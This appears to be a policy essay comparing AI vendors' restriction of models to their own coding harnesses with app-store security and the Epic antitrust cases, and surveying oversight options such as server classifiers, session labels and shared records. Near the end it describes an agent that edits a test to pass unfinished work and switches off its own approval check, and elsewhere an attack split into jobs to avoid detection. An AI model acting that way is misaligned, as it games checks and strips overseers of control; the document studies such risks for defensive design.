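Even that test could miss a real effect if few people use the new stores. Suppose 1% of European iPhone owners use an alternative store and face five times the usual risk. The average risk for all European iPhone owners would then be

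0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 5 = 1.04

times what it was before. An increase of 4% would be easy to miss among ordinary changes from year to year, and an unchanged average wouldn't show that the new stores were safe. The best comparison would be between iPhones that use the new stores and similar ones that don't. The number of users is also important for judging the total harm, since a risky store that hardly anyone visits can't do much damage.

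Apple still runs a basic check, called notarization, on apps from alternative stores in Europe. A good result there would therefore be evidence about wider choice combined with that check, not about unrestricted installation.

### Protections that follow the app

A phone has defenses that work wherever an app comes from. In its security report for 2014, Google distinguished its review of apps in its store from Verify Apps, a separate service that protected phones against harmful apps from any source. Its successor, Google Play Protect, scans more than 350 billion apps a day and can warn the user about a harmful app, disable it or remove it. In 2025 it flagged 27 million malicious apps from outside Google Play, according to TechRadar's *Google rejected nearly two million Android apps*.

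| Protection | Covers apps from the official store | Covers sideloaded apps |
|---|---|---|
| Review before publication | Yes | No, though another store may do its own |
| Removal from the store and developer bans | Yes | No |
| Scanning by Google Play Protect | Yes | Yes |
| Isolation of apps from one another | Yes | Yes |
| Permission prompts for sensitive data | Yes | Yes |
| Signature check on updates | Yes | Yes |

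Some defenses, such as Android's signature check, work without an app store. Android accepts an update only if the developer signed it with the same private key as the version already on the phone. Someone who makes a fake WhatsApp can trick a person into installing it, but can't use it to replace a genuine copy.

This makes it harder to say how much of a phone's safety comes from its store. In 2018, Google's scans found harmful apps on fewer than 1% of phones that had apps from outside Google Play. Android's other defenses presumably account for part of that low rate, although the scans miss harmful apps they don't recognize. The eightfold difference between phones that use only Play and those that don't reflects both the store's review and delivery system and any differences between their users.

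The closest AI equivalents to Play Protect, which scans apps from inside and outside the store, are the safeguards on the vendor's server and the model's safety training. Both apply whether a request comes from Claude Code or OpenCode. When Anthropic checked three incidents from its own tests, it found that the classifiers attached to the model would have done at least as well as those in Claude Code's auto mode. A vendor that cites app stores to justify restricting its models to its own harness should therefore compare that harness with a third-party harness that has all the server's protections. Comparing it with no protection at all would exaggerate the benefit.

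### Apps and agents are different things to review

A store reviews a particular version of an app, and everyone who downloads that version gets the same software. One careful review can protect 100,000 people, and if the reviewers miss something, removing the app from the store stops further downloads. The fake Chrome shows that approved apps can change, but the store can still inspect each new version.

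Reviewers can't inspect an agent's actions in advance, because they depend on what the user asks, what the files contain and what the model outputs. The same copy of Claude Code might fix a test for one user and delete a database for another. Reviewing the harness beforehand can show whether it has a sandbox or prompts the user before deleting files, but not whether a particular deletion will be a mistake. A person or a program has to judge that at the time, and the record of app stores contains little evidence about how well this can work.

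App review is a better model for the parts of a harness that stay fixed, such as its permission system, plugins and skills. A vendor could review these before letting people use them and recheck each new version. But it could do this for third-party harnesses as well as its own, as Google Play distributes apps that other companies make.

#### The user may be the attacker

In most of the phone cases, the developer is the attacker and the user is the victim. Someone who downloads a fake Chrome wants the real one and would be glad to have Google block the fake. A phone's defenses can therefore depend on the user's cooperation. Most people leave them on, and they use the official store partly because it is safer.

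Users likewise want protection from an agent's mistakes and from prompt injection, so a well-designed harness that becomes the normal choice could protect them as Google Play protects app users.

Misuse is different, because someone who wants to break into a hospital's computers has no reason to prefer a harness that reports suspicious activity. Google Play's low rate of unwanted apps is therefore weak evidence about whether confinement would stop criminals. The closest comparison in the phone market is perhaps the people who knowingly sideload unwanted apps because they like what those apps do. Neither Google's review nor its warnings kept them on Google Play.

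#### Who controls the computer

Apple makes the iPhone's hardware and its operating system, so it can stop the phone from running software it hasn't approved. An owner who objects has to buy a different phone. Google has less control over Android, but it can still change how certified phones treat apps from outside its store.

Anthropic and OpenAI have no such power over a developer's laptop. They can refuse to supply their models to a third-party harness, but they can't stop the developer from running that harness with another company's model or with an open-weight model on the laptop itself. Changing models is also much easier than changing phones, as OpenCode's users found after the January 2026 block. An AI vendor that restricts its models to its own harness is therefore likely to drive more users elsewhere than Apple would with the same rule on the iPhone.

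Companies that control a device can also use that control for their own interests. Phone makers and mobile networks had the most control over the phone and used some of it to install apps that many of their customers wouldn't have wanted. Their bloatware accounted for only 0.4% of installs in 2019 but 6.0% of unwanted ones. More than half of the bloatware installers had system-level privileges, so an ordinary user couldn't uninstall them.

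A sideloaded app can run for months without contacting the store that would have reviewed it, but an agent must send the model a request before each step. The AI vendor's server can therefore check the agent's work throughout the session, whichever harness it uses. Apple's case for a closed store rests partly on the difficulty of supervising an app once it has left the store. That argument is weaker for a vendor whose model runs only on its own servers, at least where its data agreements let it keep enough of the session to judge the agent's work.

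## Antitrust law and the security defense of closed platforms

Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, sued Apple and Google in 2020 over their control of apps, and both companies argued in court that this control protected users. Apple won most of its case and Google lost. An AI company that restricted a model to its own harness might also have to defend its safety claims in court.

### The legal test

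The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans contracts that unreasonably restrain trade and bars companies from gaining or keeping a monopoly through anticompetitive conduct. Courts usually follow a series of steps called the rule of reason to judge whether a restriction is unreasonable. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, sets out the steps in *Epic Games, Inc. v. Apple, Inc.* (2023).

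| Step | Who has to prove it | What they have to show |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Harm | Plaintiff | The restriction substantially harms competition in a defined market |
| 2. Justification | Defendant | The restriction has a genuine benefit for competition, such as a more appealing product |
| 3. Less restrictive alternative | Plaintiff | Another rule would be "virtually as effective" without significantly increased cost |
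| 4. Balancing | Court weighs the evidence | The harm outweighs the benefit, or the reverse |

A plaintiff can prove harm directly, for example by showing that prices rose or quality fell. It can also prove harm indirectly, by showing that the defendant has market power and giving some evidence that the restriction harms competition. Market power is the ability to raise prices profitably by restricting output. Courts usually infer it from a high market share and barriers that keep new competitors out.

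Most rule-of-reason cases end before a court has to examine a security claim. According to a brief the Supreme Court cited in 2021, courts had decided 90% of these cases since 1977 at the first step. A company without market power will therefore rarely have to prove that its restriction improves security.

### Why Apple's security defense succeeded

In August 2020, Epic used hidden code in Fortnite to let players pay it directly, avoiding the 30% commission that Apple and Google charged. Both companies removed the game from their stores, and Epic sued.

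A judge heard the Apple case without a jury and defined the market as transactions in mobile games. Apple had 52% to 57% of that market, which she considered enough for market power but not for a monopoly. She found that Apple's rules harmed competition. The App Store's operating margins had exceeded 75% for years, and Apple had set its commission "almost by accident". She noted that when Epic opened a store for PC games, Steam, the established store, cut its commission from 30% to 20%.

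Apple argued that its restrictions made iPhones more secure and private. On appeal, Epic replied that these were social benefits unrelated to competition. The Ninth Circuit disagreed because many customers choose a phone partly for its security and privacy. In surveys, 50% to 62% of iPhone users called these an important part of their purchase, and Epic's chief executive testified that they had influenced his decision to buy an iPhone. People who cared more about low prices could buy an Android phone.

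The court distinguished Apple's case from a 1978 case in which a society of engineers had banned its members from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that competition would lead to unsafe construction. The Supreme Court rejected the defense that competition itself was harmful, and said such arguments should be made to Congress. Apple, by contrast, had acted alone and was offering something its customers wanted. If several AI companies agreed to shut out third-party harnesses, their position would be closer to that of the engineers.

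An AI company's argument about accidents resembles Apple's, because customers want an agent that won't delete their files. Its argument about misuse is harder to fit into this reasoning, because monitoring that stops a customer from attacking a hospital protects the hospital, and the customer may dislike being monitored. The company could reply that other customers prefer a supplier whose products aren't used in crimes, but it would need evidence like Apple's surveys.

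#### Epic's alternative

Epic pointed out that Apple already had a less restrictive system on the Mac, where people can install software from anywhere. Under the Mac version of notarization, developers can submit apps for an automated malware scan, and unscanned apps carry a warning.

The Ninth Circuit compared this system with and without human reviewers. Apple's reviewers check that an iPhone app matches its description and that the permissions it requests make sense. A tic-tac-toe game, for instance, shouldn't need health data. The court accepted that an automated scan alone would not be virtually as effective as one combined with human review. Apple's evidence was fairly modest, including "some evidence" of more malware on Macs than on iPhones, and anecdotes about reviewers catching new kinds of attack. But Epic had the burden of proof, and its security expert had not considered fraud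 prevention. The appeals court could overturn the trial judge's factual findings only for clear error.

In the other version, Apple would review every app but let developers distribute approved apps wherever they liked. The Ninth Circuit said this would clearly protect security and privacy just as well. But Epic lost on this point because it hadn't explained how Apple would get paid for developers' use of its intellectual property.

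The decision supports closed platforms less than it first appears to, because the court upheld Apple's restrictions without finding that security required a single store. An article in the National Law Review argues that Epic might have won if it had proposed a more detailed alternative. Epic Games (2023) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether an alternative must be free of additional costs to the defendant, but in January 2024 the Court declined to hear the case.

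The Ninth Circuit was more doubtful about Apple's security argument for its payment system. The trial judge had accepted that argument too, but also found that Apple had not shown how its process differed from others. The appeals court said these conclusions were difficult to reconcile, but it ruled against Epic on this issue as well because Epic had not explained how Apple would be paid. An AI company might likewise be able to justify its harness's permission checks on safety grounds but not a requirement to use its interface.

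The court held that judges must still balance harm against benefit when a plaintiff fails to prove an alternative, but it expected that this step would usually confirm the result. The American Antitrust Institute's *A Mixed Bag for Antitrust Enforcement in the Tech Space* describes the requirement as welcome but of limited benefit.

Epic did win a claim under California's unfair competition law. Apple had stopped developers from telling customers about cheaper ways to pay outside the App Store, and the judge ordered Apple to let them. In April 2025, she found that Apple had failed to comply. On June 30, 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to review the finding that Apple had willfully defied the order (Constantin, 2026, *Supreme Court will hear Apple's appeal over App Store contempt finding*). Apple proposed a 15% commission in August (Law360, *Supreme Court's Apple App Store Pause Lifted After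 24 Hours*).

Indie Tooling's *Apple's link-out fee is at the Supreme Court. Run your numbers* (2026) says that the Court will hear arguments on January 11, 2027, and that as of mid-November, American developers could still link to outside payments without a fee. The case concerns Apple's compliance and fees, so it is unlikely to change the Ninth Circuit's treatment of security.

### Why Google lost

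In December 2023, a jury unanimously found that Google had broken antitrust law, even though Android was already more open than the iPhone. In *Epic Games, Inc. v. Google LLC*, Judge McKeown (2025) explains why the Apple decision didn't protect Google.

The two cases involved different markets and different conduct. The jury considered Android app distribution, where Google Play accounted for 95% of American downloads in 2020. Apple had never allowed other stores on the iPhone, so it had no rival stores there to suppress. Google licensed Android to other phone makers, then made deals that discouraged them from promoting competing stores. When Epic kept Fortnite off Google Play in 2018, Google gave 22 leading game developers payments and other benefits in return for not launching on rival Android stores.

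Google also made it difficult to install apps from the web. Users had to change a setting and might then have to click through as many as 14 warning screens. These appeared whether the app came from a trusted developer or from a hypothetical site called "illstealyourinfo.com", so they were not based on any assessment of the source. Users would at least have learned something about the app from a warning based on a malware scan. Epic found that 35% of people who started downloading Fortnite this way gave up after seeing the warnings.

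The Apple and Google rulings could encourage companies to close a platform from the start, since Google lost partly because of how it treated competitors it had let in. An AI company could face similar criticism if it promised an open API and then made deals to keep developers away from other companies' models. Offering a better harness would be much easier to defend.

#### Security after the verdict

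In October 2024, the trial judge ordered Google to distribute rival app stores through Google Play and give them access to its catalog of apps, except those whose developers opt out. Google may take "reasonable measures" to check that these stores and their apps are safe, but those measures must be comparable to its existing checks on apps. It may also charge a reasonable fee based on its actual costs.

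Disputes over technical requirements go first to a three-person committee. Epic and Google each choose a member, and those two choose the third. Google has to show that a disputed requirement is "strictly necessary to achieve safety and security for users and developers". If the committee can't resolve the dispute, either side can take it to the judge.

Former national security officials told the Ninth Circuit that the order would make it much easier for malicious actors to get onto Google Play. Microsoft, which has its own interest in opening up Android, replied that European regulators had already made Google allow outside payment methods, and no security catastrophe had followed. That is useful evidence about payments but weaker evidence about app stores. CCPL (2025), in a brief to the Supreme Court, objected that the order left important security decisions to an unaccountable committee.

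Google and Epic later proposed a settlement that would have avoided the most sweeping changes. The MIT economist Nancy Rose doubted that it would help competitors quickly enough, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in *Google and Epic Cancel Settlement, Third-Party App Stores* (Tsai, 2026). The companies withdrew the settlement in July 2026. *Android’s biggest store-within-a-store shakeup starts next week* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that the original order would therefore apply, with rival stores available through Google Play in the United States from July 22. Google requires approved stores to block malware and let users update and uninstall apps.

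The judge asked for monthly compliance reports, according to Law360's *'No Time To Waste' On Google Antitrust Reports, Judge Says*. At an August 13 hearing described in *Judge orders Google to make rival app stores easy to install* (Stanciuc, 2026), Epic's lawyer searched Google Play for "store for apps" and found no rival app stores. The judge told Google to fix the search results and remove an extra tap before installation. He also objected to a banner that he said had "no purpose whatsoever".

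### The American government's case and European law

The Justice Department and a group of states brought their own case against Apple in March 2024. They accuse it of illegally maintaining a smartphone monopoly by restricting products that would make it easier to switch phones, including messaging apps, smartwatches and digital wallets. They also argue that Apple invokes security selectively, for example by leaving messages between iPhones and Android phones less secure than messages between iPhones. In June 2025, a judge refused to dismiss the case but did not decide whether the allegations were true.

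The EU's Digital Markets Act applies to large companies that the European Commission designates as gatekeepers, including Apple and Google, and doesn't require regulators to prove harm in each case. Gatekeepers must let users install outside apps and app stores, and must let other companies' products use the same phone features as their own products. They may take measures to protect the integrity of their systems only if those measures are strictly necessary and proportionate. For outside apps and stores, they must also justify the measures.

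In March 2025, the Commission set out how Apple must let other companies' devices work with iPhones, and Apple challenged the decision in court. In April 2025, the Commission fined Apple €500 million for stopping developers from directing customers to cheaper offers outside the App Store. In January 2026, it opened proceedings to specify how Google must give competing AI services access to the Android features that its own Gemini uses.

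EU competition law also restricts companies that aren't gatekeepers if they are dominant in a market. In 2018, the energy company Enel asked Google to make Android Auto, which shows phone apps on a car's screen, work with an app for finding car chargers. Google refused, first because it had no template for that kind of app and later on grounds of security and limited resources. Italy's competition authority fined Google more than €102 million.

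The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025) held that refusing an app access to a platform can be illegal even if the app is viable without it. The rule applies when a dominant company built the platform for others to use and access would make the app more attractive. The company can refuse if access would compromise the platform's security or integrity, or would be technically impossible. Otherwise it must build any template the app needs within a reasonable time, and may be entitled to payment. The court left the final decision in the Enel case to Italy's Council of State.

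VBB (2025) notes that under the ruling, a dominant company can't refuse to build the template merely because doing so is against its commercial interests. According to Skadden's *CJEU Ruling Supports Third-Party Access to Dominant Digital Platforms* (2025), ignoring a request could itself count as evidence that the refusal was unjustified. Clifford Chance's *The Android Auto Judgment of the EU Court of Justice* (2025) points out that regulators don't need to define the affected market precisely to find this kind of abuse.

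| Situation | Who has to prove the point about security | What they have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Epic's proposed alternative for Apple | Epic | It would be virtually as effective without significantly increased cost |
| Technical requirements under the Google order | Google | They are strictly necessary |
| Outside apps and stores under the Digital Markets Act | The gatekeeper | Its protective measures are strictly necessary and proportionate |
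| The Android Auto ruling | The dominant company | Access would compromise security or integrity, or is technically impossible |

The burden of proof could easily decide a case about harnesses, because there are no published detection rates for comparing harnesses with APIs. A harness developer that had to prove open access was just as safe would probably lose for lack of evidence, and the same lack would count against a vendor that had to prove confinement was strictly necessary.

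### Is a model tied to its harness?

A company ties two products when it sells one only to customers who also take the other, or who agree not to get the other elsewhere. In the Apple case, Epic argued that Apple had tied app distribution to its payment system. A plaintiff bringing a similar claim against an AI company would argue that the company had tied a model to its harness.

The products first have to be separate. The Ninth Circuit treats products as separate if enough customers want them separately to make selling them that way efficient, no matter how closely the products work together. The court decided that app distribution and payments were separate, partly because several large companies had asked to use their own payment systems and Apple already allowed this for physical goods.

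Models and harnesses appear to be separate products by that test. OpenCode and OpenClaw supply harnesses without making the models, and Anthropic and OpenAI sell API access to people who use other harnesses. Training a model to work especially well in its vendor's own harness doesn't make the two one product, though it may be a good reason to offer them together.

#### Choice and price

The vendor must also have forced the customer to accept the second product. A vendor clearly does this when it offers a model only in its own harness, as Windsurf and Cursor did when they launched coding models without an API. OpenAI's API delays briefly had the same effect on many customers.

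Anthropic's subscription rules are a less clear case, because customers can still use Claude in OpenCode if they pay API prices. Suppose a developer's monthly Claude usage would cost $1,000 at API prices. A $200 subscription covers that usage in Claude Code, so choosing OpenCode costs $800 more a month. Many developers in that position would feel they had to take the cheaper option, even though they could use either.

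The Ninth Circuit considered a similar problem in *Cascade Health Solutions v. PeaceHealth* (2008), in which a hospital group gave insurers discounts for buying several services from it. The court recognized that discounts could make buying everything from one seller an economic necessity, which might amount to a tie. On a separate claim about the discounts themselves, it held that a discount may be illegal if subtracting all of it from the price of the competitive product leaves a price below the seller's cost of providing that product.

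Claude Code has no separate price when people use it with an API key, so subtracting the developer's $800 discount gives the harness a price of −$800, which is below cost. This result depends on the API price being the right price for the model alone. A flat-rate plan also combines heavy and light users, and a subscriber who uses only $150 worth of Claude on a $200 plan gets no discount. The $800 figure is one heavy user's estimate, and a court would need figures for many subscribers.

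#### Market power

Even a clear tie is usually lawful if the seller has no market power over the product that customers want. Some ties are automatically illegal when the seller has market power and the tie affects more than a trivial amount of business. But the Ninth Circuit refused to apply that rule to software that serves as a platform for other companies' apps. It reasoned that software companies constantly combine and separate functions, and that some combinations may benefit users in ways courts haven't seen. A harness that runs plugins could well count as such a platform, and the vendor would then get a chance to present its security defense.

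Market power is probably the weakest part of an antitrust case against any current AI vendor. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete for the same developers. For example, OpenAI welcomed OpenCode's users after Anthropic's January block. Open-weight models also limit how much a vendor can charge for ordinary work.

A harness developer could try to define a much narrower market, consisting only of harnesses for Claude. American courts sometimes accept markets built around one company's product. The leading example involves Kodak, whose customers had bought expensive photocopiers and then depended on it for parts and service. McKeown lists what a plaintiff must show:

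- Customers generally didn't know about the restriction when they bought the original product.
- Significant information costs kept them from estimating the product's lifetime cost accurately.
- Switching to another product would be significantly costly.
- The usual rules of market definition don't contradict the proposed market.

Some Claude subscribers could argue that they signed up before Anthropic enforced its restriction. But many could cancel their monthly plan and keep using OpenCode with another company's model, which would cost them far less than replacing a photocopier. A business that had built hundreds of Claude Code skills and trained its staff to use them would have a better argument.

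One vendor could still gain market power by developing a model with a valuable ability that no competitor could match for a long time. If it then closed the model's API, both the competitive harm and the safety case for confinement could be serious. The less restrictive alternative would matter most then, because the court could no longer dismiss the case by pointing to other models.

European law might give a harness developer another option, but it has limits too. The Digital Markets Act, as adopted in 2022, has no category specifically for AI models or harnesses. The Android Auto ruling applies only to dominant companies, and even a dominant vendor might already comply with it by offering API access at a fair price.

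### Fights over AI access

No court appears to have ruled on whether an AI company may restrict a model or subscription to its own harness. Two disputes over AI products' access to other companies' platforms raise similar issues.

In October 2025, Meta changed WhatsApp's business terms to exclude general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT starting January 15, 2026. Its own chatbot, Meta AI, remained in the app. Meta said the business service was meant for companies talking to their customers and that outside chatbots put a heavy load on its systems. Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the new terms in December, and the European Commission said in February that it planned a similar order. In March, Meta offered to let rival chatbots back into WhatsApp in Europe for a fee.

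Anthropic's January block was fairly similar. Both companies competed with the products they excluded, and both cited demands on their systems. But a harness developer can connect to another model much more easily than a chatbot company can replace WhatsApp, which so many people already use to talk to one another. Paid access could be a real solution or a way to keep competitors out, depending on whether the price reflects the cost of serving them.

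The other dispute concerns Perplexity's Comet, a web browser with an AI agent that can shop for its user. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, accusing it of disguising the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser and entering customers' accounts without Amazon's permission. Perplexity argues that the agent acts for users who have authorized it. In March 2026, a judge ordered Perplexity to keep the agent out of password-protected parts of Amazon's site, but an appeals court soon put the order on hold.

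Amazon relies mainly on laws against unauthorized computer access, so it doesn't have to prove that its restriction makes shopping safer or benefits competition. An AI vendor might make a similar claim against a harness that falsely identified itself as the vendor's own, as OpenCode once did. Requiring agents to identify themselves is easier to justify than banning them because it helps the platform know who is responsible, though the platform could use that information to block a competitor.

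In the harness dispute, Anthropic threatened legal action and OpenCode gave in, so no court examined Anthropic's reasons. A small developer has little reason to spend years in court when it can support another model within days.

### Can a vendor judge its own safety case?

A vendor has a financial interest in restricting its models to its own harness, because customers who get used to the harness, store their work there and build plugins for it are less likely to leave. The vendor also decides which risks to measure and how much of the evidence to publish. Google's warnings about unknown apps show that a company can present a restriction as protection without checking whether the app is dangerous.

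But the vendor may also know the most about the danger. It tests models before release, sees attempted misuse across many customers, and can study attacks it can't safely describe in public. American courts recognize that companies know their own products, and the Ninth Circuit gives "wide berth" to their business judgments when it considers alternatives.

The vendor also gets much of the blame when its model causes harm, whichever harness the attacker used. News reports about a hospital attack are likely to name Claude or GPT-6 before OpenCode. This gives vendors a sincere reason to want more control. The blame can also make them too cautious, because they are blamed for misuse on their own channels but rarely for an attack carried out with an open-weight model after a restriction made the attacker switch. A restriction could therefore protect a vendor's reputation without making the public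 safer.

If OpenAI had delayed API access mainly to lock developers into Codex, it would have had little reason to give up that advantage with Astra, so its behavior is some evidence of a different motive. Anthropic's subscription rule, by contrast, seems to have had more to do with cost than with preventing attacks.

Cost can be a legitimate reason for restricting a platform. The Ninth Circuit accepted that Apple was entitled to some payment for its intellectual property, but not that this justified a commission of exactly 30%. An AI vendor could defend a limit on heavy use of a flat-rate plan without claiming that the limit protects the public. But it would have to explain why the same usage limit in every harness wouldn't work as well.

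## Oversight without a mandatory first-party harness

A vendor can try to improve oversight while letting customers choose their harness. Phone companies have tried something similar with apps. Apple inspects apps that other stores offer to iPhone owners in the EU, and Google is making Android developers identify themselves even if they never use Google Play.

### Apple's inspection of other stores' apps

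iPhone owners in the EU can install apps from alternative stores or from the websites of developers Apple has authorized, but each app has to pass notarization first. Apple's *Changes for apps in the European Union* describes this as a baseline review for all apps, whichever channel they come through. According to MacRumors' *This is How Notarization Will Work for iOS Apps* (2024), the malware scan is automatic, and human reviewers check that the app works as advertised. Apple then signs the app, and the phone checks it again during installation.

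Epic proposed a similar alternative in its American case. Apple would review every app but let developers distribute the approved ones. The Coalition for App Fairness (2021), which campaigns for app developers, had also argued that review doesn't depend on who distributes the app. Apple disagrees, at least in part, maintaining in its *Update on apps distributed in the European Union* that outside distribution weakens its ability to detect malicious apps, act against them and help affected users. That is plausible, because a company that runs the store also handles complaints and payments. But nobody appears to have published malware rates for iPhones that use outside stores, so it is hard to say how much protection is lost.

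Notarization is meant to be narrower than App Store review. An app for browsing pornography, which Apple wouldn't allow in its own store, passed notarization and became available through the alternative store AltStore PAL. Snell explains in *AltStore pokes the bear* that Apple legally has to notarize apps that are free of malware and other security threats.

Apple has also refused an app for a reason that had little to do with security. It rejected Mini vMac, a program that imitates an old Macintosh computer, citing the license for Apple's Mac operating system (*Mini vMac for iOS Rejected via Notarization*, 2024). The German civil liberties group Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte asked the European Commission to investigate notarization (*Complaint against Apple Digital Markets Act*, 2025). The Free Software Foundation Europe, which contributed to the complaint, considers notarization of mobile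 apps illegal (FSFE, 2025).

An AI vendor that inspected outside harnesses would have the same conflict of interest, because it may compete with them, as Anthropic does with OpenCode. The vendor could limit the problem by publishing a short list of security reasons for refusing a harness and letting an independent party hear appeals.

### Google's register of Android developers

Google's developer verification establishes who made an app without inspecting the app. Developers prove their identity to Google and register each app, showing that they hold its signing key. If Google bans a developer for spreading malware, that developer needs a new identity to try again.

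The rule took effect on September 30, 2026, in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, for apps from Google Play and six phone makers' stores. *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Google will extend it worldwide from January 2027, starting with the same seven stores and adding every other source over several months. The rule applies to certified phones, which come with Google's services. F-Droid, a store for open-source apps, counts these as more than 95% of Android devices outside China, according to *Google Sets Sept. 30 Deadline for Android Developer Verification in Four Countries* (The Hacker News, 2026).

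#### The route for unregistered apps

People can still install unregistered apps through what Google calls the advanced flow. The owner turns on an option in the developer settings, authenticates, restarts the phone and waits 24 hours, and can then allow unregistered apps for seven days or indefinitely (Keverenge, 2026, *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*). Programmers who install apps from a computer with a tool called adb don't have to wait.

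The delay is meant to disrupt scams in which a caller pressures the victim into installing a malicious app. A day later, the caller may be gone and the victim may have talked to a friend. A vendor could use a similar delay to protect someone whom an attacker has persuaded to turn off a harness's permission checks. It would be much less useful against a user who is a criminal, since they could wait out the delay.

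Registered apps already account for over 99% of Android installs worldwide, by Google's count. Few people will therefore notice the rule, but the figure doesn't measure whether it reduces malware. If one install in a thousand is harmful, all the harmful installs could be within the unregistered 1%, or many could come from registered developers. Google could learn more by comparing the first four countries with others. However, the first phase covers participating stores, so the comparison can't show the rule's effect on apps from websites.

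#### The objections

In February 2026, 41 organizations signed an open letter against the rule. Nextcloud (2026), an open-source software company, published the full text. The signatories argued that Android already has warnings, signing keys, Play Protect and isolation between apps, and that Google had presented no evidence that these were insufficient. Google had published a malware comparison by then, but had not explained how it counted. The signatories also objected that one company would be able to disable any app across Android, and asked for "less restrictive alternatives".

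Some of the signatories have a commercial or practical interest in the outcome, but so does Google. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, pointed out that Google announced the rule while fighting the court order to open Android to rival stores. EFF said registration could give Google "a new lever for maintaining its app store monopoly".

F-Droid builds apps from their published source code, so users can be confident that an app matches the code, whoever wrote it. According to heise's *F-Droid*, the project said it couldn't force independent contributors to register and couldn't take over their apps' identities, and it predicted that the rule would end F-Droid in its current form. Google has since published a guide to registering apps that appear in open-source collections. The rule hadn't been applied to those collections by November, so the prediction remains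 untested.

Google has also made concessions for students and hobbyists, who can skip the fee and the government identity check if they share their apps with no more than 50 devices, up from an original limit of 20. Keep Android Open, the campaign that hosts the letter, overstates the change when it says Google will "irrevocably" block owners from running the software they choose, because the advanced flow still lets them do so. Google could remove that flow later, though.

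### Labels for users and sessions

AI vendors can start by asking outside harnesses to label each API request with its session and user, which is much simpler than a register of developers. OpenAI's safety identifiers label users, and both Claude Code and OpenCode label sessions.

With user labels, OpenAI can suspend one suspicious person instead of a customer's whole organization. Labels could also improve detection, since Magnet caught many more attacks by combining evidence from one user's sessions. OpenAI hasn't published detection rates for its labels, called safety identifiers, and they could work less well than Magnet because the party sending them may be dishonest. A reseller can give every request a new label, and a thief with a stolen API key can invent them. The approach therefore depends on cooperation from the businesses between the vendor and the user, and it works best when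 those businesses want to keep their accounts.

### Checks on the server for every channel

A vendor needs less cooperation to run the same safety checks on its server for every customer, whichever harness they use. OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra's tool use this way, and Anthropic attached cybersecurity classifiers to Claude Fable 5. In Anthropic's review of three incidents, the closest thing to a measured comparison with a harness, those classifiers did slightly better than Claude Code's auto mode.

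When a cloud company such as Amazon runs the model and holds the prompts, the vendor may also need that company's help to investigate misuse.

Server checks still miss what the harness doesn't send to the server, and they can raise false alarms whichever harness the customer uses. A vendor that applies a bad classifier everywhere could cause displacement without restricting harnesses, much as the blocks on reverse engineering did.

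*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, recommends against relying on detection alone while research on prompt injection is still maturing. It favors adding fixed limits on tools and actions that the agent can't bypass. Some of those limits have to be in the harness or the computer it runs on, so server checks aren't enough on their own.

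### Access based on identity

Vendors can also limit riskier abilities to people they have some reason to trust. OpenAI began testing this in February 2026 with Trusted Access for Cyber. The company acknowledged that its earlier restrictions had made legitimate security work harder. Teams that needed more permissive models could apply to an invitation-only program. Approved users still had to follow rules against stealing data, spreading malware and testing systems without authorization.

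Verifying a user's identity gives the vendor information that even a complete session log may lack. A hospital's security team and a criminal can send the same request, but the team can show that it works for the hospital.

The harness does little to help decide who should get access, which is why OpenAI can offer GPT-6 Cyber through its API. But an approved user can still turn to crime or have their password stolen, and a trustworthy user's agent can still delete the wrong database.

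Approval could reduce or increase displacement. Matt Brown, the researcher who was buying hardware to run models himself, might have stayed if approval had protected him from sudden refusals, but people who can't or don't want to prove who they are might leave. Anthropic's requests for selfies and identity documents didn't end the resale of Claude access in China, and OpenAI expected many models with strong cybersecurity skills to become widely available, including open-weight ones. OpenAI didn't report in its announcement how many attacks the program prevented or how many defenders it helped. It could start by reporting how often its classifiers wrongly flag users before and after approval.

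### The vendor's harness inside other products

Anthropic's terms and Google's December terms already let other companies build on the vendor's unmodified harness. For work on a user's computer, this keeps nearly all the benefits of restricting models to their vendors' harnesses, including the vendor's permission checks, session labels and updates.

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an attack that had been split into separate jobs. Claude Code could record each job, but only an outside program contained the plan connecting them. The developer of a legitimate scheduler could, with little effort, have it send a label that links its jobs.

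The arrangement also doesn't help a competitor that improves the harness itself, for example by building a better sandbox. Neither Anthropic nor Google appears to have published figures comparing accidents or misuse in these products with those in third-party harnesses.

### Agents on the vendor's servers

A vendor can see much more when it also supplies the computer on which the agent works. A copy of Google's documentation from June 2026, kept by Tech Dev Notes, describes an Antigravity agent that developers can start with a single API call. It uses the same harness as Google's Antigravity coding program and works in a Linux sandbox that Google hosts. In one example, a developer asks the agent to read Hacker News, summarize the top ten stories and save the results as a PDF. Google's servers run the model, fetch the pages and create the file, so Google could record the whole job and stop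 a command while it was running.

Developers can also connect the agent to functions on their own systems. In the documentation's example, the agent requests the weather in Tokyo, the developer's computer looks it up, and the result goes back to Google. If the function issued refunds instead, Google would receive the requested amount and whatever the developer's computer reported, but couldn't check that the money had moved. Google is similarly limited in what it can check when the agent uses tools on outside servers.

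Claude Managed Agents works in much the same way, and both companies make hosting optional. The risk of displacement is therefore low, but people planning misuse can choose another channel. Honest customers may also have reasons to avoid hosting. A bank may not want its ledgers in Google's sandbox, and a developer testing a device on a desk may need an agent that can reach it. Neither company appears to have published evidence that hosted agents do less harm than similar agents elsewhere.

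### Shared records

If every harness kept records in the same format, an employer could change harnesses without rebuilding its monitoring. OpenTelemetry already provides a common way to send such records. But a log showing that an agent deleted a file is hard to interpret without knowing which permissions the agent had at the time.

Gertler and colleagues propose a standard description that would supply this context. It covers eight parts of the harness, including its tools, memory, sandbox and permission model, and identifies which model the harness ran. It separately records what the maker released, what could change, the settings at the start of the task, important changes during the task and the state at the end.

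They illustrate the need for this with an agent that edits a test to accept unfinished work, gives a new tool permission to write files, and then turns off the approval that governed that tool. Each change might look minor alone, but together they leave the agent with more power and weaker supervision. A description of the harness as released would not include any of them.

Claude Code's settings can supply much of the release description, but as Gertler and colleagues note, the harness doesn't automatically produce the proposed records of a task's start, changes and end. An investigator can partly reconstruct the changes from other logs. The same is presumably true of many third-party harnesses, so they and Claude Code would both need changes to meet a common standard.

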